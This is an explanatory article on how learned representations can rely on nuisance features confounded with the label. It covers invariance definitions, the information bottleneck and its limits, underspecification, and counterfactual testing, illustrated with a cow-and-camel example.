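# Invariance and nuisance variables in learned representations: when a representation that looks correct relies on confounded features

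## What are signal, nuisance and invariance?

In machine learning, a representation is the internal description that a model computes from an input and uses to produce its output. For a neural network that classifies photographs, the input x is the grid of pixels, the representation z is the list of numbers that one of the network's layers computes from those pixels, and the output is a prediction of the label y, such as the name of the animal in the picture. A representation is invariant to an aspect of the input if it stays the same when that aspect changes. Invariance to aspects that are irrelevant to the task is useful because the classifier can then work on pictures unlike those in its training set.

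A model can learn to rely on an irrelevant aspect of its input when that aspect occurs together with a relevant one in the training data. For example, cows stand mostly on grass, so a classifier can learn to label any green landscape "cow". It will score well on ordinary photographs but fail on a cow at the seaside. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) showed this with a commercial image tagger. The tagger returned "cow" with a score of 0.99 for a cow on an alpine pasture. For a cow on a beach, its top five tags included water, beach and seashore but no animal. For another seaside picture, its closest tag was "mammal".

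Three pictures are weak evidence, but a larger test supports the same conclusion. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) took 50 photographs from each of 33 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and used an image-editing model to place the objects in 20 different settings. The accuracy of CLIP, a widely used model that matches images to text, fell by an average of about 24 percentage points on the resulting 33,000 pictures. The drop was close to zero for some classes and more than 50 points for others. Part of the drop may come from the editing, which can also distort the objects.

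The signal is the part of the input that should determine the answer, here the animal itself. The background is a nuisance, but both can end up in z. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) defines a representation as any z whose probability distribution depends on x alone, so z can never hold more information about y than x does. Computing a representation means keeping some of the input and discarding the rest.

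Current image models keep much of the background. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) pasted objects onto unrelated backgrounds to make 300,000 pictures, then compared each picture's representation with the sum of the representations of its two parts. They used cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The average was about 0.91 for SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same type as CLIP, 0.82 for CLIP, and 0.66 for DINOv2, which learns from images without text. In SigLIP 2, z for a cow in a field therefore points in nearly the same direction as "cow" plus "field", though this doesn't show whether the model's output uses the field.

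### Three meanings of "nuisance"

In statistics, a nuisance variable is one that an analysis must account for even though it is not of interest itself. For example, an agronomist comparing fertilisers on plots with different soils has to account for the soil because it also affects yield. Soil is a nuisance variable here only because the question is about fertiliser.

Achille and Soatto use a narrower definition from information theory. A variable n is a nuisance for the task if it affects x and is uninformative about y, which they write as I(y; n) = 0. Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. Camera tilt is a nuisance if photographers tilt the camera equally often for cows and for camels. Achille and Soatto prove that when the label is discrete, one can write any input as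 x = f(y, n), a deterministic function of the label and of an n independent of it. Their proof that invariance can follow from compression also relies on this independence. But in a collection where most cows stand on grass, the background is informative about the label, so it is not a nuisance under this definition, even though it is irrelevant to whether an animal is a cow.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start instead from the judgement of the analyst who builds or uses the model. Their variable "captures information that should not influence predictions", and it may well correlate with the label. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, work with the same kind of variable; their example is cows on grassland and penguins near snow.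 Data alone cannot determine whether a variable is a nuisance in this sense, so someone has to decide based on how the model will be used. Veitch and colleagues note that predicting a reviewer's verdict from a film's genre may be reasonable for one application and unreasonable for another. Below, *nuisance* always means a variable that affects the input but should not affect the answer, whether or not it correlates with the label in the data.

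### Where the correlation comes from

Suppose a shop wants to predict from the text of a product review whether readers will vote it helpful, and treats the review's sentiment as a nuisance. Veitch and colleagues describe how the type of product could link sentiment to helpfulness votes. Books may get more positive reviews than clothes do, and people who buy books may also be more likely to vote reviews helpful. Positive reviews would then get more helpful votes even if being positive doesn't make a review more helpful. This is called confounding, a correlation between label and nuisance that comes from a common cause.

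The confounder is the common cause, here the type of product, and it need not appear in the text. The model receives only the confounded feature, the cheerful wording, which predicts votes because it is a proxy for the product type. Some writers use "confounder" more loosely, but *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reserves the term for a variable that causes both the predictor and the outcome, and warns that looser use makes models harder to interpret.

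*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) shows why the distinction matters with an experiment on text classification. A hidden coin flip U, the confounder, influences the label. A second variable copies U imperfectly and determines an artificial feature inserted into the text, the confounded feature. The training data are divided into two environments, subsets that each have their own relation between nuisance and label. The copy is wrong 1% of the time in one environment, 10% of the time in the other, and always in the test data. U influences the label in the same way throughout, so it still predicts the label equally well in the test data, while the confounded feature becomes misleading.

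Selection can create a correlation between two variables that share no common cause, because it determines which examples enter the dataset. Veitch and colleagues imagine a training set restricted to films with at least 100 reviews. Most romantic comedies reach that number, but horror films do so only when they are excellent. Horror is therefore correlated with high scores in the training set, even if the two genres are equally good across all films.

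Grunenwald and colleagues add a mechanism in which the label itself produces an irrelevant feature, without a hidden cause or a filter. This would happen if a clinic stamped a mark on the scans of patients it had already diagnosed.

Cows and pasture could be correlated in pictures for more than one reason. Climate influences both which animals live in a place and what grows there, which would be confounding. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), which contrasts cows on pasture with camels in the desert, attributes the correlation to selection bias in the pictures. The counts of animals and backgrounds could be the same in both cases.

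### Three kinds of invariance

For a nuisance such as rotation, mathematics has an exact vocabulary. A group is a set of transformations that one can chain together and undo, for instance turning a picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Write g·x for the input x after the transformation g. A function f is invariant to the group if

f(g·x) = f(x) for every g in the group and every input x.

Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein (2025), in *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning*, illustrate invariance with a face recogniser that gives the same output for all four orientations of the Mona Lisa. The definition doesn't refer to a dataset, and anyone who can apply the transformation can test for invariance. Whether invariance is desirable depends on the task. Mouli and Ribeiro (2021), in *Neural Networks for Learning Counterfactual G-Invariances from Single Environments*, point out that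 a half-turn makes a handwritten 6 look like a 9. Many nuisances also don't fit the definition. For example, no simple formula turns a pasture into a beach, and once an editor has painted over the pasture, it can't be recovered from the new picture.

Statistical invariance requires z to be independent of n across a population of inputs, or I(z; n) = 0. Knowing z then doesn't help in guessing the background. Since the condition depends on the distribution of inputs, the same network can satisfy it on one collection of photographs and violate it on another.

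Counterfactual invariance goes back to individual inputs. Veitch and colleagues write X(n) for the input that would have arisen had the nuisance taken the value n and all else stayed fixed. Two such inputs, X(n) and X(n′), form a counterfactual pair: the same cow in the same pose, once on grass and once on sand. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if

f(X(n)) = f(X(n′)) for all values n and n′,

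leaving aside cases of probability zero.

Natural photographs seldom come in such pairs. *SwordBench* (2026) describes CounterAnimal as a dataset of 45 animals, each shown in its typical habitat and against uncommon backgrounds, such as polar bears on grass. The bears on grass are not the same individuals as those in the typical habitat, and Agarwal and colleagues found that the two halves of the dataset also differ in pose, scale and viewpoint. CLIP misclassified 32% of the pictures in the easier half and 47% in the harder one, but when they traced the errors to regions of the image, they could attribute nearly the same share to the background, 6.2% and 7.3%. That attribution depends on their method for locating the regions that matter. Even so, lower accuracy on unusual photographs is weaker evidence that a model relies on the background than a changed answer within a counterfactual pair.

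A predictor can satisfy the statistical condition and still violate the counterfactual one on every input. Fawkes and Evans (2023) give a minimal example in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, adapted here to photographs. Half the pictures show grass and half show sand. Each also has a frame number, which is equally likely to be odd or even whatever the background. A classifier labels a picture "cow" if it shows grass and has an even number or shows sand and has an odd number, and "camel" otherwise. Its output is independent of the background, since it labels half the grass pictures and half the sand pictures "cow". But switching the background of any picture while keeping its frame number changes the label. Formally, the output is N ⊕ U, where N is the background, U is a fair coin flip (here, whether the frame number is odd or even) and ⊕ is addition modulo 2.

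Such failures can be common even when independence holds. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions bounds the probability that a predictor gives the same answer on both members of a pair. In their two-variable example, if the output is 0 half the time whatever the value of the nuisance variable, causal models that generate identical observed data range from those where the outputs match in every pair to those where they match in none.

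The three conditions cannot be ranked from weakest to strongest. Mouli and Ribeiro study nuisances that act through a group of transformations, and prove that counterfactual invariance implies group invariance but not the reverse. The reverse fails because the order of transformations can matter. Suppose the label depends on how far someone has turned a picture, and the nuisance is an upside-down flip. A predictor may be unaffected by upside-down flips of the finished picture. But if the flip comes before a quarter-turn, its effect on the finished picture is a left-right flip, which may change the prediction. The two kinds of invariance coincide when any earlier nuisance transformation can be replaced by a nuisance transformation applied at the end, which holds when the nuisance transformations form a normal subgroup of all the transformations involved.

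Counterfactual invariance does not always imply statistical invariance either. According to a theorem of Veitch and colleagues, the kind of independence it implies depends on how the data arose. If the input causes the label, as the text of a review causes its helpful votes, and there is no selection, the output must be independent of the nuisance, even if there is confounding. If the label causes the input, as an animal's species causes the shape in the picture, the theorem guarantees independence only among examples with the same label. The same guarantee holds when the input causes the label and the correlation comes from selection, provided that the signal is enough to predict the label once the nuisance is known.

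### An example with two features

A small example makes these definitions concrete. Let the label Y be 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel, with both equally common, and reduce each photograph to two binary features, x = (S, N). The signal S is 1 if the shape in the picture is cow-like. The nuisance N is 1 if the ground is green. S matches Y 90% of the time, the exceptions being blurred pictures, animals half out of the frame and wrong labels. N also matches Y 90% of the time. Given Y, the two are independent, so a blurred cow is no more likely than a sharp one to stand on sand. A thousand photographs then divide, on average, like this:

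| | Shape matches label | Shape does not match |
|---|---|---|
| **Background matches label** | 810 | 90 |
| **Background does not match** | 90 | 10 |

A rule that uses S alone and a rule that uses N alone are therefore each right 900 times.

Changing only the nuisance turns (S, 1) into (S, 0). The rule f(x) = S gives the same answer for both inputs in every such pair, so it is counterfactually invariant, while f(x) = N gives different answers. S is still not independent of N. They agree in 820 of the thousand photographs because both tend to match Y. Among the cows alone, S and N are independent, since 90% of the cows on grass have a cow-like shape, as do 90% of the cows on sand. Veitch and colleagues derive this independence within each label for inputs that the label causes.

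Puli and colleagues write the distribution of such data as p(y) · p(n | y) · p(x | n, y). They let only the middle factor, the relation between nuisance and label, vary between settings. In the example, that factor is the 90% match between background and animal. The match could be 50% or 10% in a dry country where cows graze on bare ground and camels pass through irrigated fields, but the animals' shapes would be as reliable as before.

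## When does learning a task remove the nuisance by itself?

A classifier trained to label photographs of cows and camels might learn to ignore the background without being told to, since a representation that keeps only what the label requires discards the rest of the picture. Achille and Soatto proved that a representation that carries no more information about the input than the task needs is also as insensitive as possible to nuisances. Their theorem requires the nuisance to be independent of the label, and the background in this example is not independent of it.

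### Information, sufficiency and compression

The theorem measures uncertainty by entropy, H(y) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y). With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a fair coin flip has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The conditional entropy H(y|z) is the average uncertainty about y that remains for someone who knows z. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(y; z) = H(y) − H(y|z).

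Mutual information, I(y; z), is never negative, and learning z reduces uncertainty about y exactly as much as learning y reduces uncertainty about z. Conditional mutual information, I(y; z | n), is the reduction in uncertainty about y from learning z for someone who already knows n.

In the example of cows and camels, H(Y) is 0.693 nats, as for the coin flip. The shape S leaves 0.325 nats of uncertainty, so S carries 0.368 nats about Y. The background N carries the same amount. When shape and background agree, the odds are 81 to 1 that they indicate the right animal. When they disagree, as in 180 of the thousand photographs, the two animals are equally likely. The average uncertainty given both is 0.179 nats, so S and N together carry 0.514 nats about Y.

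A representation z of an input x is sufficient for the label y if it preserves all the information x contains about y, so that I(z; y) = I(x; y). The raw input is always sufficient, so sufficiency alone doesn't force a model to discard anything. A sufficient representation is minimal if it keeps as little information about the input, I(z; x), as sufficiency allows. A minimal representation can still have many dimensions, because a long list of numbers can carry less information than a short one.

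Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, looked for a compromise between the two requirements: a short code for one signal that preserves as much information as possible about another, such as the information that pictures of faces hold about people's names. Achille and Soatto write the quantity to minimise as

H(y|z) + β I(z; x).

H(y|z) is the lowest average cross-entropy loss that any classifier could reach from z. β is the penalty for each nat of information that z keeps about the input. As β approaches zero, compression matters only for choosing among representations that predict equally well, so the minimum is a minimal sufficient representation.

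Invariance does not appear in the formula. Soatto and Chiuso (2014), in *Visual Representations*, had listed it as a separate requirement, defining an optimal representation as a minimal sufficient statistic that is also invariant to nuisances. Invariance alone is easy to achieve. In their example, averaging an image over all its rotations about the centre leaves concentric circles that no such rotation can change, but destroys much of the content. Achille and Soatto's theorem gives conditions under which sufficiency and minimality imply invariance.

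### The theorem and its proof

Let n be a nuisance independent of y, let z be sufficient for y, and let n affect z only through x. Then

I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(x; y).

The right-hand side is a surplus, the information that z keeps about the input beyond what the input reveals about the label. A representation can't know more about the nuisance than this surplus. The proof takes six lines:

1. Since z depends on y and n only through x, it can't hold more information about them than about x: I(z; y, n) ≤ I(z; x).
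2. The chain rule splits the left-hand side into I(z; n) + I(z; y | n), so I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(z; y | n).
3. By definition, I(z; y | n) = H(y|n) − H(y|z, n).
4. Because y and n are independent, H(y|n) = H(y). This is the only step that uses independence.
5. Extra knowledge never increases uncertainty on average, so H(y|z, n) ≤ H(y|z). Therefore I(z; y | n) ≥ H(y) − H(y|z) = I(z; y).
6. Since z is sufficient, I(z; y) = I(x; y). Substituting this into line 2 gives the bound.

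Achille and Soatto also prove a partial converse. There is always some nuisance for which the bound holds with equality, up to a gap no larger than H(y|x), the uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing the whole input. If the input determines the label, the gap is zero. A minimal representation then also has zero surplus, because the label itself would be a sufficient representation. A sufficient z is therefore independent of every nuisance exactly when it is minimal. If the input leaves some doubt about the label, full independence may be impossible, and Achille and Soatto call a representation "maximally insensitive" if it keeps as little information about n as a sufficient representation can.

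Achille and Soatto rejected a weaker definition of nuisance that would allow n to be correlated with the label y. Under that definition, n is a nuisance if it adds no information about y once the picture x is known, I(y; n | x) = 0. When the picture determines the label, no variable can add information about it, so every variable would count as a nuisance, including the shape of the animal.

They do mention spurious correlations between nuisances and labels as a reason for wanting invariance, but they are referring to correlations in the training dataset. A finite sample can contain chance correlations even when n and y are independent in the population, for instance if the photographer happened to tilt the camera for most of the cows. Compression is a sensible defence against those. The theorem does not cover a correlation that persists however many pictures one collects.

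### Does training compress?

Even for an independent nuisance, the theorem helps only if the trained network is close to minimal. Achille and Soatto argue that noise during training and narrow layers push networks toward this. They illustrate it with a network that predicts 40 attributes of faces, such as hair colour and expression, from small pictures. A second network generated pictures with the same representation. As the pressure to compress increased, the generated faces kept the attributes, while background and hairstyle varied randomly.

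In *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025), Yang, Kar and colleagues apply the independent case to classifiers trained on a single type of image, such as X-rays. They prove that a minimal sufficient representation loses all features that mark an image as an X-ray if these are independent of the features that determine the diagnosis. The model may then fail to detect images that aren't X-rays. Detectors built on classifiers of medical images had a false-positive rate of 53% at a true-positive rate of 95% when the out-of-domain images were handwritten digits, which look nothing like a scan. This result fits the theorem, but a detector can also fail because it makes poor use of information still in the representation. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that full compression may not occur in practice.

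Direct measurements conflict on whether networks compress their input during training, as Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) describe in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*. In 2017 Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that small networks first fit the labels and then compress the input. Saxe and colleagues found no compression phase in networks with the common ReLU activation function, but Gabrié and colleagues later found that such networks can compress if the task contains irrelevant information. The results depend heavily on how researchers estimate mutual information, which is hard for large layers.

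Spiridonov and colleagues avoided the estimate by testing how well a decoder can reconstruct small patches of a layer's input from the layer's output. In seven of nine image classifiers, the recoverable share of the variance fell from nearly all in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last, counting only layers whose filters span more than one pixel. But layers with random weights lose information too, and training increased the loss in some architectures and reduced it in others. Some of the apparent learned compression therefore comes from the layers' dimensions. The measure also covers one layer at a time, so it doesn't show how much of the original picture reaches the network's output.

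### When the background predicts the label

Suppose that compression works perfectly. The proof shows what happens if the nuisance and the label are correlated. Line 4 no longer holds, and H(y|n) equals H(y) − I(y; n) instead. Carrying the extra term through the remaining lines gives

I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(x; y) + I(y; n).

Achille and Soatto do not state this result, but it follows from the same steps. Even a representation with no surplus may therefore hold as much information about the nuisance as the label does.

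In the cow example the original bound is false. S alone carries 0.368 nats about the label and a sufficient representation has to carry 0.514, so it can't discard N. The most compressed sufficient representation counts how many of the two features indicate "cow". When the features disagree, the count doesn't record which one indicates "cow", but this loses no information about the label because both labels are then equally likely. The original bound limits the count's information about the background to its surplus, 1.04 − 0.51 = 0.53 nats, but the count carries 0.57. The corrected bound allows 0.89. The count changes every time the background changes, so this minimal sufficient representation violates counterfactual invariance on every photograph.

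A higher price on information doesn't help either. The table compares five representations by the two quantities in the information bottleneck objective, in nats.

| Representation | Uncertainty left about the label, H(Y\|z) | Information kept about the input, I(z; x) | Does changing the background change z? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 0.325 | 0.693 | Never |
| Background only | 0.325 | 0.693 | Always |
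| Whether shape *and* background both point to "cow" | 0.287 | 0.677 | If the shape is cow-like |
| Number of features that point to "cow" | 0.179 | 1.040 | Always |
| Both features | 0.179 | 1.165 | Always |

The yes-or-no test for a cow-like shape on green ground predicts the label better than shape alone and keeps less information about the input, so shape alone doesn't minimize the objective for any β. The difference doesn't show up in accuracy, because the best possible classifier is right 90% of the time with any of the five representations. The background only improves its estimate of how likely it is to be right.

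Shape and background also have identical entries in both numerical columns, because swapping them leaves the example's table of a thousand photographs unchanged. Any criterion computed from the joint distribution of S, N and Y will therefore give the two the same score. Preferring the shape requires information from outside that distribution, such as matched views of the same animal on different backgrounds.

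Compression can still remove a nuisance that is correlated with the label. Suppose the shape were always clear and always matched the label, while the background still matched it 90% of the time. The shape would then be sufficient, so a minimal representation would keep only the shape. That representation would still share 0.368 nats with the background, because both are correlated with the label, and the corrected bound gives the same figure. But changing only the background would not change z. Learning the task can therefore remove a model's reliance on a correlated nuisance if the signal contains all the information the input has about the label. In the original example, the background adds 0.146 nats of information about the label beyond what the shape provides, and compression preserves that information.

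### Two attempts to restore the independence

Achille and Soatto show that any input is a function of the label and a variable independent of the label, but applying the theorem to that variable does not ensure that a representation ignores the background. In their construction, all the cow pictures form one line and all the camel pictures another, each in some order, and n is a picture's position in its line, as a fraction between 0 and 1. The position is independent of the label, and label and position together identify the picture. But the same position can correspond to grass in the line of cows and sand in the line of camels.

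To apply the construction to the two-feature photographs, let A be 1 if the shape is the wrong one for the animal, and let B be 1 if the background is the unusual one, each with probability 10%. Then the shape is S = Y ⊕ A and the background is N = Y ⊕ B, where A and B are both independent of Y. The theorem therefore applies to B, but B records only whether the background is usual for the animal, not what the background is. A representation that consists only of the background relies completely on the nuisance, yet it is perfectly invariant to B, because half the pictures with usual backgrounds show grass, as do half of those with unusual ones.

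Another possibility is to compare only pictures with the same label. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck*, split the information that z keeps about the input into a part that identifies the label and a part that varies within each label:

I(z; x) = I(z; y) + I(z; x | y).

Zhang and colleagues work with groups of labels, which can be single labels. If n affects z only through x, then I(z; n | y) ≤ I(z; x | y), even if n depends on y. They therefore penalise the information z carries about x within labels as well as the total, and report the clearest gains in classification with little training data. But the within-label penalty applies to everything that varies within a label. In the example, shape alone and background alone each carry 0.325 nats within a label, so they are penalised equally. If every cow stood on grass and every camel on sand, the background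 wouldn't vary within a label, and the within-label penalty would be zero for a model that used only the background.

### Criteria that draw on more than the data

*The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2024) starts from the same defect. Its example is a study of mutations and body mass in mice that mixes laboratory and wild-derived strains. Mutations common in the lighter wild-derived strain will predict low mass even if they don't affect it, and the ordinary information bottleneck will preserve them. The paper replaces I(z; y) with the information gained about y by setting z through an intervention. This excludes the misleading mutations, but it requires knowing the effects of interventions or being able to compute them, for instance because every mouse's strain is recorded.

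Wang and Jordan (2024), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, also define a good representation causally. In their model, annotators look at a picture and assign the label, so the picture causes the label and nothing else influences both. Write Y(Z = z) for the label that the picture would have received had its representation taken the value z. A representation is non-spurious to the extent that it has a high probability of sufficiency,

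P( Y(Z = z) = y | Z ≠ z, Y ≠ y ).

A feature's probability of sufficiency is how often adding it to pictures that lack both the feature and the label makes the label appear. Adding a dog's face to a picture without a dog makes annotators write "dog", but adding grass doesn't. "Sufficiency" here concerns what produces the label, whereas in the information bottleneck it concerns what predicts the label. Grass can therefore help predict "dog" and still have a probability of sufficiency of zero.

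Wang and Jordan call a representation efficient if it has a high probability of necessity, meaning that removing the feature from a picture that has both the feature and the label is likely to make the label disappear. The combination of a dog's face and four legs fails this test, because a dog with one leg out of view is still a dog. Efficiency plays a role similar to minimality, and it depends on the collection of pictures. If many of the dogs face away from the camera and annotators still label them correctly, a dog's face isn't necessary for the label.

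Because these definitions refer to labels on altered pictures, they separate shape from background, which no information measure on S, N and Y could do. But they are hard to estimate from unaltered pictures. Wang and Jordan derive a lower bound on the probability that a feature is both necessary and sufficient. The bound is the probability of the label after switching the feature on, minus its probability after switching the feature off. In a simulation with two correlated features and a label that depended on only one, using the bound correctly identified the other as spurious. In that simulation, the label was independent of the irrelevant feature once the relevant one was known.

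The cow example lacks this property because its label is the true animal, which influences both shape and background. If we apply the bound as though the picture caused the label, then for a cow-like shape, changing the ground from sand to grass seems to raise the probability of "cow" from 0.50 to 0.99. The bound is 0.49 for the background and, by symmetry, 0.49 for the shape. The causal definition would still be right about the background, but the estimate would rely on a false assumption about where the labels came from.

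*When sufficiency is insufficient* (Kalburge and Lengyel, 2025) proposes the functional information bottleneck, a method from neuroscience for testing whether a network computes with probabilities or merely passes its inputs along in another format. Instead of mutual information, the method uses probes, small models trained to read a quantity out of a network's internal activations. A representation counts as sufficient if a probe can recover the posterior, the probability of each possible answer given the input, and as minimal if another probe can't reconstruct the input. Minimality matters because a network that copied its inputs would pass the test for sufficiency.

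They tested this on networks that estimate a stimulus from the activity of two simulated populations of 50 neurons. The nuisance was the overall strength of the response, which varied from trial to trial, much as contrast varies between pictures. It was independent of the stimulus, which is the favourable case for compression. The networks learned the task, and the posterior could be decoded from their activations. In most conditions the input could be decoded too, about as well as from a network built to copy it. Recurrent networks that tracked a moving quantity discarded some of their input, but far less than the ideal solution would, even with only five hidden units. The networks were small and the tasks were simple, chosen because the correct posterior is known. Still, the results show that good performance doesn't imply a minimal representation, even when the nuisance is independent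 of what the network has to estimate.

Kalburge and Lengyel also describe a weaker form of compression, in which the network's activations still encode the nuisance but a linear readout does not use it.

When a nuisance is correlated with the label, whether a representation passes depends on which posterior the probe has to recover. The posterior computed from the thousand photographs uses the background, so the count of features that point to "cow" would pass as both sufficient and minimal. An analyst could instead compute the posterior from a model of the world in which cows and camels stand on grass equally often. That posterior depends on shape alone, so the count would fail for keeping too much information. In this case, the analyst's model makes the background independent of the animal, which it isn't in the photographs.

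Wang and Jordan consider the case where the signal and the nuisance, here the animal and the grass, are perfectly correlated in the training data. Their algorithm would learn neither. It searches for features with a high lower bound, but it can estimate that bound only for features that still vary once the common causes of the pixels are known. Two perfectly correlated features would both be functions of those common causes, so the algorithm would exclude them.

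## Why can ordinary test data not show which feature a model uses?

Developers usually test a model on held-out data, which they take from the same source as the training data and set aside before training. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, so do most cows in the held-out photographs. A model that relies on the grass instead of the animal will therefore score as well on the held-out photographs as it did in training.

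### Three predictors with the same accuracy

In the running example, the shape S and the background N each match the label 90% of the time. One predictor could use only the shape, and another only the background. A third could make the best use of both by following them when they agree and flipping a coin when they disagree, since the two animals are then equally likely.

The table gives their accuracy on natural photographs, on photographs where the background is independent of the animal (nuisance-randomised), and on photographs where the background matches the animal only 10% of the time. The last column shows how often changing only the background changes the prediction.

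| Predictor | Natural | Background randomised | Correlation reversed | Predictions that change with the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| Background only | 90% | 50% | 10% | 100% |
| Both, with ties broken at random | 90% | 70% | 50% | 50% |

The combined predictor guesses at random when the two features disagree. In a thousand natural photographs, it is right on the 810 where both features match the label and on half of the 180 where they disagree, for a total of 900. With randomised backgrounds, both features match the label in only 450 photographs and disagree in 500, so it is right on 700. Changing a photograph's background always switches the features between agreeing and disagreeing. The predictor therefore gives a definite answer for either the original or the changed copy and guesses on the other, so its two answers differ half the time.

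A larger held-out set doesn't help show which feature a model uses. Increasing the set from a thousand photographs to a million reduces the standard error of each accuracy from about one percentage point to 0.03 points, but all three estimates still centre on 90%.

Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy loss (log loss), the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. The predictors do differ on this measure, but the difference favours the wrong one. As calculated earlier, adding the background to the shape lowers the best possible loss from 0.325 to 0.179 nats, so training pushes a model towards using the background. Held-out photographs give the same two figures, so the model that uses the background appears better on test data too.

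Randomising the background raises the combined model's log loss to 0.57 nats. Reversing the correlation raises it to 0.97 nats, which is worse than the 0.69 nats from always giving each animal a probability of one half. The model is 99% confident whenever shape and background agree, but in the reversed collection it is wrong in half of those cases. The shape-only model's log loss stays at 0.325 nats under both changes.

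Held-out data can reveal more if someone has recorded the background of each photograph. Of the thousand natural photographs, 100 have an unusual background for the animal. The shape-only predictor is right on 90 of these, the combined predictor on 45, and the background-only predictor on none. But this comparison requires knowing in advance which nuisance to record and having enough exceptions to it. The exceptions may also differ from the other photographs in more than background, as the animals in unusual habitats did in pose and scale.

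### When shape and background always agree

Now suppose there are no exceptions: every cow has a cow-like shape and stands on grass, and every camel has a camel-like shape and stands on sand. Only two combinations of features ever occur, and four rules label both correctly:

- follow the shape;
- follow the background;
- answer "cow" only if both features point to a cow;
- answer "cow" if at least one of them does.

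These rules give identical answers on every photograph in the collection, however large it is. Their answers differ only for a cow on sand or a camel on grass, and the collection contains neither. Sorting the photographs by background no longer helps, because each background appears with only one kind of animal.

An analyst can still find out which feature a particular model uses by showing it an edited picture of a cow on sand. The data cannot show which feature the model *should* use, because shape and background are interchangeable in it. Deciding this requires information from outside the data, such as knowledge of what makes an animal a cow, or the observation that a cow moved to a beach is still a cow. Photographs from a region where cows live on sand would also help, but only if we assume that the feature that stays reliable across regions is the signal.

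In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors that perform about equally well on held-out data. One of their examples is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference.

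For instance, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.4 with D = 5 both give growth of 0.2 per day. They fit the early data equally well, but the model's equations imply that 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and 15% in the second. Epidemiologists can't determine which is right by collecting more early case counts. D'Amour and colleagues note that they instead use outside data, such as studies of how long patients carry the virus and how often people meet.

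### Equal test scores, different behaviour

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failures, in which the best predictor for the training distribution has to use the misleading feature. Their example of a structural failure is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious ones. The marks may reflect information that isn't otherwise in the picture, so ignoring them lowers accuracy. In the cow example, using the background improves log loss but not accuracy, so the problem is a structural failure when judged by log loss and underspecification when judged by accuracy.

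To detect underspecification, researchers trained the same model repeatedly and changed only the random seed, which determines arbitrary choices such as the network's starting weights. Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, had an average accuracy of 75.9% on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. The copies that did better on ordinary pictures were not detectably better on pixelated ones. This experiment shows that held-out accuracy leaves some behaviour undetermined. It doesn't show that the networks relied on a confounded feature, because pixelation isn't correlated with the label.

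Their experiment with BERT, a language model from 2018, comes closer to that. They trained 100 versions to rate how similar two sentences are, and every version's ratings had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with people's ratings. They then had each version compare "a doctor is walking" with "a man is walking" and "a woman is walking", and repeated this for other professions. The difference between the two ratings had a correlation of 0.7 with the actual share of women in each profession in some versions, but only 0.3 in others. The usual test score barely indicated which versions relied more on the stereotype.

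### How to build and score a counterfactual test

The sentences about doctors form a counterfactual test, in which an analyst compares a model's answers within counterfactual pairs. Consistency is the share of pairs in which the answer stays the same, as it should when only the nuisance changes. In the cow example, changing the background of every natural photograph reverses the correlation. The three predictors then score 90%, 10% and 50% on the edited photographs, and their consistency is 100%, 0% and 50%.

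An analyst needs to measure both consistency and accuracy. A model that answers "cow" to everything is perfectly consistent but right only half the time. Accuracy can also stay the same when answers change, because the changes can cancel out. On photographs with randomised backgrounds, the background-only predictor is right 50% of the time both before and after the edit, although every answer changes. The share of pairs in which both answers are right combines the two measures. It is 90% for shape only, 0% for background only and 45% for the combination.

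Some models also give different answers to the same input. If the combined predictor were shown each natural photograph twice, it would give different answers on 9% of them, because 18% are ties. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of elementary questions in groups of four related prompts, tested 18 current models. They could solve nearly every question within several tries, but often failed to repeat the success on another run or a slightly different version. An analyst should therefore compare the changes after an edit with the changes between repeated runs on the original.

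A test can also change the signal and keep the nuisance, for example by adding a third leg to a picture of a chicken and asking how many legs it has. The correct answer is now "three", so a model that repeats its original answer is wrong. It may be relying on the nuisance, or it may have missed the extra leg. Researchers therefore count how many of the wrong answers are "two", the usual number for a chicken, and check that people can see the edit.

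The edit itself can fail in several ways:

- **It changes the true label.** If one edit in ten does so, a perfect model will change its answer on a tenth of the pairs and appear to rely on the nuisance.
- **It leaves traces.** A model may react to the image editor's artefacts. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, therefore produced their ordinary pictures with the same image generator as the altered ones. They kept a picture only if two people who didn't know the intended answer both gave it.
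- **It doesn't happen.** When Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, asked an image generator for an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often drew the usual four.
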